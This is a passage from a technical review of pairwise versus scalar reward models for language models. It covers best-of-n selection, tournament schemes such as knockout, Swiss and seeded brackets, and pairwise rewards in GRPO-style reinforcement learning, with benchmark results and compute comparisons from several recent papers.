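| Majority vote, no judge | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the selector averages the step scores. PairJudge beats the best scalar model on MATH-500 by about 7 points, but majority voting, which returns the most common answer, is a stronger baseline and beats every scalar and process model in the table. PairJudge beats majority voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on Olympiad Bench. The paper describes PairJudge as consistently better than majority voting, but PairJudge lost in two of the 18 combinations of benchmark, language model and number of solutions.

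PairJudge's advantage was largest on problems where most of the solutions were wrong, which is where a majority vote is least useful. In the second-hardest quarter of MATH-500, with solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, it chose a correct solution for 89% of problems. The two reward models that Liu and colleagues compared it with on these problems each did so for 62%.

The bracket rules make the comparison somewhat harder to interpret because they use the final answers, while the scalar baselines simply picked the solution with the highest score. A popular answer enters the tournament many times, so one wrong verdict can't remove it. A scalar model could get similar protection if the selector added up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

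*Reward Reasoning Model* reports larger gains. Its judges chose the best of 32 responses in a knockout tournament on three sets of questions with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH and GPQA (graduate-level science). The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 66.8% accuracy and the 32-billion-parameter judge 77.4%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model, averaged 55.8% on the same responses. Taking five votes per match raised the judges' averages to 68.2% and 79.7%, but used five times the judging compute.

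### How many comparisons are worth making

The same paper compared a knockout with an all-pairs comparison on eight solutions to each MATH problem. For all pairs, it converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. It also tried both schemes with eight votes per pair:

| Scheme for 8 solutions | Judgments | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
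| All pairs | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| All pairs, eight votes | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Increasing the number of judgments from 7 to 224 raises accuracy by about half a point. Using a larger judge is a much better use of the compute. Seven judgments by the 32-billion-parameter model take about as many operations as 32 by the smaller one, if their verdicts are equally long. The large judge's knockout should therefore take little more compute than the small judge's all-pairs comparison, and it is 1.5 points more accurate.

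*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also settled on a knockout. Its reference method, which takes more compute, chooses the response with the most wins over all pairs. Several judges voted on each match, and the majority preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. The paper concludes that a correct solution is unlikely to be eliminated, whatever the bracket. That conclusion depends on several solutions being correct. At this accuracy, a single correct solution among 16 would survive four rounds only 60% of the time, whereas with four correct solutions the knockout would return one of them about 90% of the time.

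*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used a sequential scan in random order for all its best-of-n results with a pairwise model. A knockout tournament uses the same number of comparisons but is less vulnerable to errors in them.

Swiss-system tournaments, common in chess, are designed to make the most informative comparisons. Players meet opponents with similar records in each round, and no one is eliminated. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method for a language model choosing among its own solutions. The model rates both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10. The algorithm first compares every solution with a minimum number of others. It then repeatedly sorts the solutions by their current score and compares neighbours that haven't yet been paired.

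A solution's score is its weighted win rate. If the ratings are $r_i$ and $r_j$, the comparison gets the weight

$$w_{ij}=\max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant that stops close comparisons from counting for nothing. A win by 10 to 1 has weight 1, and a win by 6 to 5 has weight 0.11, unless $\tau$ is larger. The total number of comparisons is one, two or three times the number of solutions. For 16 solutions that is at most 48, where comparing all pairs takes 120.

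On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B with 48 comparisons chose a correct solution 76.3% of the time with Swiss pairing and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues later reached the opposite conclusion with 128 candidates, averaging over 20 runs at each budget. They found that random pairs gave more stable rankings at the same budget, probably because a judge is less consistent when the two solutions are of similar quality, although Swiss pairing had fewer systematic errors on the programming problems. Their test is more thorough, but it used eight times as many candidates, and Swiss pairing may still be better for 16.

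With very few candidates, the choice of scheme matters little. *Mid-Harness* (2026) describes choosing among four possible actions at each step of an agent that works in a computer terminal. Comparing all pairs takes six judgments, which can run in parallel, and one version of the judge writes a single token for each.

### What reading two responses together contributes

Unlike the scalar models they outperform, PairJudge and the reward reasoning models take two responses as input and generate reasoning. They also have different base models and training data. A few comparisons separate the effects of these differences.

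*Reward Reasoning Model* includes a control called DirectJudge, which uses the same base models and training data as the paper's reasoning judges and also reads two responses, but gives its verdict without reasoning. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, adding reasoning raised accuracy from 79.5% to 90.0% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 90.9% to 98.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. In the other categories, it often lowered accuracy. The larger judge fell from 85.1% to 81.1% on difficult chat questions, and the smaller one from 85.5% to 80.7% on safety. Averaged over the whole benchmark, reasoning raised accuracy by 2.0 points for the smaller judge and 0.8 points for the larger one. A developer who wants to select chat responses may therefore gain little from the extra compute that written reasoning requires.

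The evidence on pairwise models without reasoning is mixed. PairRanker beat the models that score responses separately, but the pairwise model without reasoning in the PairJudge experiments did worse on average than all three scalar reward models on both benchmarks. This result makes it unlikely that PairJudge won mainly because it read two solutions together, but it doesn't prove that scoring responses separately is better, since the models also had different training data.

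Liu and colleagues ran a closer test by training a one-response judge on the same problems and solutions as PairJudge, with the same training compute. Both judges reasoned before giving their verdicts. PairJudge correctly labelled solutions as right or wrong 70.4% of the time on MATH and 64.2% on Olympiad Bench, compared with 67.7% and 56.9% for the one-response judge. But the two solutions in each test pair always had different answers, so at most one could be correct. This helps a judge that sees both.

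In best-of-n selection the gap nearly closed. The team let the one-response judge discard the solutions it considered wrong and took a majority vote among the rest:

| MATH-500, solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B | $n=16$ | $n=32$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-response judge and majority vote | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| PairJudge knockout | 78.3% | 78.9% | 79.2% |

PairJudge leads by three or four problems out of 500. The team matched compute only for training, but the two methods also use similar compute for selection because they need about the same number of verdicts. The gap between Whitehouse and colleagues' one-response and two-response judges was similarly small.

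Singh and colleagues found much larger gains from comparison, using judges with no special training. With 16 solutions, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 66.1% to 73.3% on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, when it compared solutions instead of rating each on its own. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 39.4% to 46.1%. Comparison also helped with real software repairs, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 issues from public Python projects. Using the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, rating patches separately resolved 28.3%, and comparing them resolved 33.3%.

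These comparisons allowed up to three times as many judgments for pairs as for single ratings, so the team also compared the methods at equal numbers of model calls, counting both writing and judging. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 33% of the programming problems with separate ratings and 45% with pairs. The rating method used 32 calls to write solutions and 32 to rate them, while the pairwise method used 16 to write solutions and 48 to compare them. With the same number of calls, the pairwise method uses about 25% more compute, assuming a 500-token problem, 1,000-token solutions and verdicts, and three times as much compute to write a token as to read one. That difference seems too small to explain the 12-point gap.

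A better explanation is that the judge gave too many solutions the top score when it rated them separately. In one programming problem, it gave 12 of 16 solutions the maximum of 10 and chose one that was too slow to pass, although four of the 16 were correct. Comparing solutions forces the judge to look for differences. But such ties are a weakness of generative judges that choose from ten whole numbers, and a trained scalar reward model returns a continuous score that almost never ties. Singh and colleagues' results are good evidence for comparing solutions rather than asking a language model to rate each one out of ten, but much weaker evidence for replacing a scalar reward model.

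Training a judge to rate responses one at a time doesn't fully close the gap. Singh and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge them, one rating solutions separately and the other in pairs, with the same number of samples per problem. On LiveCodeBench v5, the pairwise version selected a correct program 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the separate-rating version. However, the pairwise version made 32 comparisons for 16 programs and had also become better at writing programs, so only part of the difference comes from selection.

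### RewardBench 2 and choosing one of four

A reward model that is more accurate on pairs can be worse at best-of-n selection. On the original RewardBench, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar model scored 94.3% and the 32-billion-parameter reward reasoning model scored 91.2%, but the reasoning model beat the Skywork model by more than 20 points in choosing among 32 responses. Much of this reversal comes from the type of question. When *Reward Reasoning Model* tested pairs from the same three sets of checkable questions, the Skywork model got 48.6% right, which is about chance, and the reasoning model got 80.7%.

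On most prompts in RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the best of four responses, which is harder than picking the better of two. Guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and a model that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the best response above all three others 73% of the time. With so few responses, compute doesn't limit the testing of either pairwise or scalar models.

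The category with several equally correct answers tests whether the model ranks them all above the incorrect ones. A scalar model can do this by giving the correct answers similar scores. A pairwise judge that must pick a winner, like the reward reasoning models, cannot rate two answers as equal in a single verdict. It would need to compare them repeatedly or return a probability near 50%.

So far the benchmark gives little reason to prefer richer models of preference. Bradley-Terry models and the General Preference Model scored almost the same in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Both read each response separately, so the tests don't show whether reading responses together would help.

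### Giving the other side the same compute

Buvanesh and colleagues matched cost most carefully. They had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B choose among 128 of their own solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They measured cost as the total price of all tokens read and written, and each method could spend up to the price of rating every solution separately three times. One method gave every solution those three ratings and averaged them. Another used Swiss pairing. The third, the team's own, repeatedly divided the solutions into random groups of four and rated each group in a single call.

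Rating solutions in groups of four beat the better of the other two methods by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles, and reached the same accuracy for 17% to 41% less money. On programming, all three methods peaked at about the same level. Rating solutions together also produced fewer systematic errors than rating them alone. Comparison therefore still helps after accounting for cost, at least for language models that judge their own work.

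More compute helped up to a point. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, let $p$ be the chance that the method scores the incorrect one at least as high. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is squared bias, which disappears only if $p$ goes to 0. The second is variance, which disappears as repeated ratings push $p$ towards either 0 or 1. If a judge prefers the wrong solution 70% of the time, averaging many ratings makes it prefer that solution almost always. The team estimates that consistent mistakes like this would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error as compute grows. Even the best method averaged 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Larger groups didn't solve this, and groups of eight made the bias worse on programming.

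Still, the one-response method in this study is a generative judge. None of these studies sets out to give a trained scalar reward model the same budget as a pairwise one, with the difference spent on more responses, a larger model or an ensemble. Using the earlier example of 16 responses, the budget would stretch this far:

| Pairwise method for 16 responses | Scalar model could be larger by | Or choose among |
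|---|---|---|
| Classifier, knockout | 1.6 times | 19 responses |
| Classifier, all pairs in one order | 12.5 times | 77 responses |
| Reasoning judge, knockout | 3.4 times | 29 responses |
| Reasoning judge, all pairs in one order | 27.5 times | 157 responses |

These figures assume 1,000-token verdicts, a policy the same size as the judge, and three times as much compute to write a token as to read one. The last column includes the compute used to write the extra responses. Instead of using a larger model, the developer could average the scores of several models of the original size (12 for the all-pairs classifier).

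The PairJudge results allow a rough test of giving scalar reward models more responses to choose from. In all six combinations of benchmark and language model, PairJudge choosing among 16 solutions was more accurate than any of the three scalar models choosing among 64. For a 100-token problem with 400-token solutions, and models of similar size, choosing among 64 with a scalar model uses more compute in total than choosing among 16 with PairJudge, unless PairJudge's verdicts are longer than about 1,700 tokens. The extra solutions did little to improve the scalar models' accuracy. With solutions by Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the three models' average accuracy fell from 52.7% with 16 solutions to 51.4% with 64.

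A majority vote makes better use of the extra solutions. With 64 solutions, it beat PairJudge with 16 in three of the six combinations and lost in the other three. For the smaller language models, with verdicts of 1,000 tokens, the two methods use about the same amount of compute. So on problems with short final answers, the main alternative to a reasoning pairwise judge may be to sample more solutions and take a majority vote. This doesn't work for open-ended writing, which has no matching answers to count.

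The reward reasoning results also provide a test against a larger scalar model, in which the 7-billion-parameter pairwise judge beat the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model by 11 points. If the prompts and responses were as long as in the example, the two would use equal compute when the judge's verdicts were about 1,200 tokens long, and the judge would use more if its verdicts were longer. But the Skywork model had scored no better than chance on pairs from these questions, so a scalar model trained to recognise correct answers would be much harder to beat. None of these experiments includes the ensemble version of the test.

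## Experiments on reinforcement learning with pairwise rewards

In reinforcement learning, the judge must evaluate new responses at every step, so comparisons add up quickly. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using 16 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. One pass through the data took 600 steps. Over those steps, scoring every response once takes about 77,000 judgments, while comparing all pairs among each prompt's responses takes about 269,000.

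### Turning comparisons into rewards

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training on rollout groups, each response has an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in its group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. A scalar reward model supplies $r_i$ directly. A developer with a pairwise judge has to derive it from the comparisons, and can use:

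- the win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that a response wins
- the rank, with rewards spaced evenly from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst
- the average mark, if the judge marks both responses in each pair
- a Bradley-Terry fit, which allows for some responses having met stronger opponents than others.

Computing advantages from ranks instead of average marks can make training discourage a response that it would otherwise reinforce. Suppose four responses have average marks of 9.0, 8.8, 8.7 and 3.0. Advantages computed from these marks are +0.64, +0.56, +0.52 and −1.73, so training reinforces the first three responses about equally. With ranks, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training discourages the third response, although it is nearly as good as the best.

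When the judge compares all pairs of responses in a group, the average win rate is always one half, however good the responses are. A developer therefore can't track progress by watching the reward, and Yang and colleagues relied on a separate benchmark.

Two earlier methods also rewarded responses for winning comparisons. One is Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2023), which treats training as a game between two language models. Each writes a response, and the pairwise model's preference between the two determines the payoff. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which makes sense even when preferences are cyclic. A response is valued by its average chance of beating the opponent's responses, and a single comparison gives only a very noisy estimate of that chance.

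Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, estimates this average by sampling five responses per prompt and comparing them with each other. If a response's estimated win rate is $P$, training tries to change the logarithm of its probability in proportion to $P-\tfrac12$. The comparisons took little compute because five responses make ten pairs and the judge, PairRM, has 400 million parameters. Pairwise proximal policy optimization (2023) needs no pairwise judge, because it samples two responses, scores each with a scalar reward model and trains on the difference between the scores.

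### How many comparisons a group needs

More recent work uses large generative judges and groups of 8 or 16, so the number of comparisons matters more. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested five comparison schemes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan journeys using map and ticket searches. The judge, Qwen3-Max, received the prompt and two complete *trajectories*, each consisting of the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. It scored both trajectories in each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the team added up the scores.

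The scheme they recommend is a knockout with seeding. In an ordinary knockout, the two best responses may meet in the first round, and one of them then ends up with the same rank as much weaker responses. To avoid this, the team first makes a rough ranking:

1. The policy writes one response by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This response is the anchor. The policy writes the others with random sampling.
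2. The judge compares every other response with the anchor, which takes $n-1$ comparisons. The marks from these comparisons determine the seeds.
3. The best seed meets the worst, the second-best meets the second-worst, and so on. The knockout takes another $n-1$ comparisons.
4. Responses that survive longer rank higher. Average marks separate those that went out in the same round.

The other schemes were the anchor comparison alone, a Swiss-system tournament, a double-elimination tournament (in which a response drops out after two defeats) and all pairs. The team trained with each scheme, using groups of eight, and then had two judges compare the trained model's plans with reference plans. The test set had 50 queries for each of five kinds of task. The published results show a large difference between one of these, searching for places nearby, and the other four:

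| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 responses | Mean win rate | Nearby search | Average of the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

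The seeded knockout almost matched the all-pairs comparison with half as many comparisons per prompt, 14 instead of 28. The judge compares each pair in both orders, so this takes 28 calls instead of 56. But nearly all the differences between schemes come from the search task. On the other four tasks, the averages lie within 1.4 points of each other, with the seeded knockout lowest, and seven comparisons with an anchor did as well as 28. A win rate measured on 50 queries has a standard error of around 7 points, so the large gaps on the search task are probably more than evaluation noise, though they may still reflect variation between training runs.

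Generating more responses helped more than comparing them more thoroughly. With the seeded knockout, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of two and 41.8% for groups of 16. A knockout among 16 responses needs 30 comparisons, about as many as comparing all pairs of eight, and its mean win rate was 9 points higher. Judging compute is almost the same, but total compute is higher because the policy generates twice as many responses. This time the improvement came from the other tasks, whose average rose from 23.2% to 35.7%, while the score on the search task fell slightly.

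Yang and colleagues used a knockout without seeding and repeated it with new random brackets. Each response earns a point per win, summed over the repeats. For eight responses, three repeats take 21 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs. Each call includes two responses in both cases, so the call counts are comparable. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, returned only the winner's number, so it used almost all its compute for reading.

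The scores are from Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports, after one and two passes through the training data. The hours are for the first pass:

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Hours | Score, one pass | Score, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-response scoring, five methods | 8 or more | 11.48 on average | 35.95–42.79 | 32.14–50.71 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
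| One knockout | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that three knockouts beat all pairs by 6 points after one pass, with 25% fewer calls and 24% less time. After two passes, however, three knockouts were almost 3 points behind. Four knockouts did much worse than three after one pass and much better after two. Every figure comes from a single training run, and these reversals suggest that much of the difference between settings is due to chance.

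The average over all ten tournament settings is more reliable than the result from any one of them. It was 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, about 1 point above all pairs each time. On HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical questions, tournaments scored between 51.05 and 52.54, and all pairs scored 51.69. Tournaments therefore seem to do about as well as all-pairs comparison, and some of them process far fewer tokens. In one version, the judge reads four responses per call and picks two winners, so a round takes three calls. With the prompt and response lengths of the earlier example, that is 13,500 tokens, compared with 70,000 for all pairs and 12,000 for scoring each response separately. This version scored 48.79 after one pass and 53.14 after two, better than all pairs both times.

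If tournaments do have a small advantage, the shape of the reward might explain it. Extra information can't, because comparing all pairs covers every pair that a knockout could. With a judge that never makes mistakes, all-pairs win rates for the best three of eight responses are 1, 0.86 and 0.71, while average knockout points, rescaled from 0 to 1, are 1, 0.48 and 0.33. The knockout therefore pushes the policy harder towards the single best response, which may speed up learning.

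The hours in the table are a poor measure of how much compute the comparisons use. Each extra knockout added 3 to 5 hours, so on that trend a run with no comparisons would take about 55 hours. One-response scoring took 11.48 hours, even though it made eight calls, which is more calls than a single knockout needs. Something other than the comparisons must account for most of the difference, perhaps longer reports or more web searches by the policy. Four knockouts also took 15 hours less than comparing all pairs, although both made the same number of calls.

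A developer can start comparing responses before the whole group is finished. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare each new response with the best, the median and the worst of those that have already arrived. The second response can be compared with only one earlier response and the third with two, so a group of $n$ takes $3n-6$ comparisons when $n$ is at least 3. This is as many as comparing every pair for groups of three or four, but fewer for larger groups. Groups of eight take 18 comparisons instead of 28, and groups of 16 take 42 instead of 120.

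Because the responses face different opponents, a win against the current best response should count for more than a win against the worst. The team therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, with a penalty on extreme scores. Averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, this method scored 53.9, while comparing all pairs scored 53.5.

In another variant, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) picks a random response from the group, called the pivot, and compares it with each of the others in both orders. For eight responses, this takes 14 calls, against 56 for all pairs in both orders. The pivot differs from ArenaRL's anchor only in how it is chosen. A poor pivot loses to almost every other response, so wins and losses alone would do little to distinguish the others. The judge scores both responses in each comparison,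 so two responses that both beat the pivot can still get different scores.

### What comparison adds to scoring one response at a time

ArenaRL's main result is a 41.8% win rate on travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with one-response scoring. Both methods used the same judge and rubrics, but the judge was given only the final answer when scoring one response and the whole trajectory when comparing two. The gap could come from comparing responses, from including the trajectory, or from both.

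Results on a second task suggest that it matters whether the judge sees the trajectory. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to write research reports, the model trained with GRPO produced a valid answer for only 17% of test queries, down from 32% before reinforcement learning. Most failures came from searches that filled the model's context before it could answer. The model trained with ArenaRL produced a valid answer for 99% of queries. Only a judge that sees the searches can mark down a policy for wasting them.

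Writing tasks offer a cleaner comparison because they involve no tool calls. The average score on them was 80.30 with ArenaRL, 73.60 with GRPO and 72.17 before reinforcement learning. The gap between the two methods is much smaller here relative to the scores, but still considerable given that GRPO added only 1.43 points. Qwen3-Max, which compared responses during ArenaRL training, also judged the travel and research evaluations alongside Claude 4 Sonnet, which may favour the ArenaRL model. The automated verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

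In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, both kinds of judge read the same final reports. After one pass, all five methods that score one response at a time were 3 to 10 points behind the method that compares all pairs. After two passes, one of the five, GDPO, had caught up, with 50.71 against 50.57 for all pairs. GDPO puts the scores for each rubric item on a common scale before adding them up. Umer and colleagues found a similar benefit from rescaling each quality separately when they trained with embeddings.

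However, GDPO isn't a low-compute method in this experiment. Its judge scores each of five to seven rubric items in a separate call, so eight responses take 40 to 56 calls. But the judge reads only one report per call, and a developer could probably get all the item scores in one call per report. When a different model judged the policies after one pass, GDPO scored 33.53 and all pairs scored 35.50. The four knockout settings scored between 38.64 and 43.06, which makes it less likely that they had merely adapted to the training judge's preferences.

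Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of comparison from the effect of having a judge at all. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers, where a program can supply the reward. This fails when all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, because every advantage is then zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. They kept the program's reward for mixed groups and sent only the uniform ones to a judge, which could prefer a sound proof to a lucky guess. The average scores were:

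| Source of the reward | Groups sent to the judge | Judge calls per group, averaged over all groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0% | 0 | 46.3 |
| One-response judge only | 100% | 8.0 | 47.3 |
| All-pairs judge only | 100% | 28.0 | 51.6 |
| Program and one-response judge | 47% | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Program and all-pairs judge | 45% | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Program and live opponents | 43% | 7.7 | 53.9 |

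Sending only the uniform groups to a one-response judge raised the score by 5 points. Replacing that judge with a pairwise one added another 2.2 to 2.6 points. So about two thirds of the improvement over the program alone didn't require comparing responses. The one-response judge was also limited to marks of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a group where every answer is correct, most responses would probably get the same mark, which would bring back the problem of zero advantages. A judge that marks out of 100 might have closed part of the gap with the pairwise judge.

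Judging the uniform groups also saved compute on generating responses. With the program alone, the training system discarded those groups and had the policy write more responses to fill the batch, about 908 per step, compared with 455 with live opponents. Live opponents cut the time per step by 27%, and all pairs cut it by 41%. Live opponents used fewer judge calls but saved less time, partly because the policy trained with them wrote longer responses. These times leave out the judge's hardware. The judge in the main experiments was a 685-billion-parameter model, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that running it takes additional GPUs. The judge also saw the correct answer to each problem, which wouldn't be possible for open-ended writing.

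All of these one-response baselines are generative judges. Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta ran a test against trained scalar reward models. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,000 ordinary chat prompts. For the pairwise reward, they had an untrained copy of the same model mark both responses in each pair from 0 to 10, and averaged the marks over all pairs. The two scalar reward models had 8 billion parameters each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on two parts of a harder benchmark, ArenaHard 2.0, for a policy that reasons before it answers:

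| Reward | AlpacaEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Scalar model (Athene) | 38.0% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Scalar model (Skywork V2) | 43.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Pairwise judge | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

The pairwise judge beat both scalar models on hard prompts and came close to the better of the two on creative writing. In a second test, with the policy's reasoning switched off, it led on all three measures. This is impressive for a judge with about a fifth as many parameters, but it used more compute. At the lengths in the earlier example, 56 judge calls that each generate 1,000 tokens take about five times as much compute as eight scores from the larger scalar model, assuming that generating one token takes as much compute as reading three.

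Unlike the scalar models, the pairwise judge both reasons and compares responses, and the same team's experiments on mathematics show the effect of reasoning alone. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems whose answers a program can't easily check, and every judge evaluated one response at a time. The average score on five competitions was 35.2 before training. Training with three scalar reward models gave 29.8, 36.0 and 36.1. A generative judge no larger than the policy gave 38.8, and a 32-billion-parameter judge that the team had trained on the policy's own responses gave 43.4. Generative judges can therefore train a policy better than scalar models without comparing responses, at least in mathematics, where a judge can check each step.

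### Training on pairs and scoring one response at a time

Some researchers use comparisons only to train the judge, as is standard for Bradley-Terry reward models. The judge then scores each response separately, so reinforcement learning needs only $n$ judgments per group. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to generative judges that write a critique before giving a score.

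A generative judge is harder to train like this because its marks are random. Asked twice about the same response, it may write two different critiques and give two different marks. Song and colleagues therefore have it mark the chosen and the rejected response $G$ times each. They then reward each critique by comparing its mark with all the marks in the other group. For mark $s_i^c$ of the chosen response, the reward is

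$$r_i^c=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\big(s_i^c-s_j^r\big)$$

where $s_j^r$ are the marks of the rejected response. This is the Bradley-Terry probability from the first section, averaged over the other group. A critique of the rejected response gets a higher reward when its mark is lower.

Suppose the judge writes two critiques of each response, scoring the chosen response 7 and 8 and the rejected one 6 and 8. The chosen response's scores earn rewards of 0.50 and 0.69, so training reinforces the critique that led to 8. The rejected response's scores earn 0.81 and 0.38, so training reinforces the critique that led to 6. This moves the two responses' scores apart without giving the judge a correct score for either. The team also tried simpler versions, such as rewarding a score if it falls on the correct side of the other response's average.

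How much compute ArenaRL's seeded knockout saves depends on the method it replaces. In the earlier example of 16 responses, if writing a token takes as much compute as reading three, comparing all pairs in one order takes about nine times as much compute as a one-response generative judge. The knockout would take about 2.3 times as much as that judge in one order and 4.6 times as much in both. Song and colleagues stress the comparison with all pairs when they contrast $O(n)$ with $O(n^2)$.

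Song and colleagues report that IRPM scores 2.8% higher on average over three benchmarks than earlier generative judges that rate one response at a time, and performs nearly as well as the leading pairwise judges. They also report that policies trained with IRPM do at least as well as those trained with pairwise judges. If other groups confirm this, it would be a strong argument against comparing responses during reinforcement learning.

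PaTaRM (Jian and colleagues, 2026) also trains a one-response generative judge on pairs. Song and colleagues list its accuracy on two benchmarks, in which a judge has to prefer the better of two responses, next to that of pairwise judges:

| Judge | Reads | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | one response | 73.1% | 80.5% |
| PaTaRM, 8B | one response | 78.7% | 84.3% |
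| Reward reasoning model, 7B | two responses | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B | two responses | 72.4% | 80.1% |
| J1, 8B | two responses | 73.4% | 85.7% |
| Reward reasoning model, 32B | two responses | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| J1, 32B | two responses | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Among models of around 8 billion parameters, PaTaRM scores higher than all three pairwise judges on RM-Bench and lower than only one on RewardBench. Part of this advantage comes from its base model, Qwen3-8B, which scores higher on RM-Bench than two of the trained pairwise judges even before PaTaRM training. The 32-billion-parameter judges score much higher, but this may be due to their size as well as their format.

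High accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a judge can distinguish the similar responses in a rollout group. Song and colleagues left out training pairs in which annotators had only a slight preference, which removed noisy labels but also many of the close cases that resemble a rollout group. This makes it harder to tell whether their judge can distinguish such responses.

### Whether scores bunch together as the policy improves

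The main argument for comparing responses in reinforcement learning is that separate scores no longer rank them reliably as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues call this *discriminative collapse*. As training goes on, the responses to a prompt become more alike, and a judge that scores them separately gives them all between 0.8 and 0.9. If the scores vary at random by a similar amount, their order is mostly chance. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns tiny random differences into advantages of normal size.

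The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues scored the responses to one query repeatedly and found that the variation from repeated scoring was comparable to the variation between responses. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is or whether it grows during training.

The training results also don't fit well with the claim that scores become useless as the policy improves. On travel planning, GRPO with one-response scoring ended at 16.4%, exactly where it had started, so there was no improvement to make the scores useless. A better explanation is that the judge couldn't distinguish the responses even at the start, or that it needed the tool calls to do so. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GDPO gained 10 points during the second pass, when the supposed collapse should have been worse. One other method with separate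 scores did lose 6 points during that pass, so the problem may occur with some ways of using the scores.

Pairwise judges also have trouble with similar responses, as shown by the order effects that Feng and colleagues measured. Ranks hide this problem because a group of eight always gets the same advantages, from +1.53 for the top-ranked response to −1.53 for the bottom-ranked one, even if all eight are equally good and the judge has ordered them at random. Zhou and colleagues found that their tournaments produced larger advantages than one-response scoring, but the method guarantees that the rewards are spread out, so this result doesn't show how often the order is right.

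To compare the two kinds of judge fairly, a researcher would have to measure how much of the variation in rewards repeats when the judge sees the same group again. If true differences in quality have standard deviation $t$ and random errors have standard deviation $e$, the repeatable share is

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+e^2}$$

When $t=e$, it is one half, and averaging seven independent marks per response raises it to seven eighths. For a group of eight responses, this takes 56 calls, the same number as ArenaRL's all-pairs comparison in both orders, but each marking call reads only one response instead of two. Neither averaging nor repeated comparison removes a judge's consistent errors.

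A trained scalar reward model doesn't have this random error, because it gives the same response the same score every time. Its scores can also be close together and still be in the right order. The argument about collapse and the ties that Singh and colleagues found are therefore mainly reasons against asking a language model for a score. A scalar model can still rank similar responses wrongly, and it will make the same mistake each time it scores them.

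*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be extremely slow if the model's scores vary little over the responses that the policy tends to generate. A less accurate model whose scores vary more can train the policy faster.

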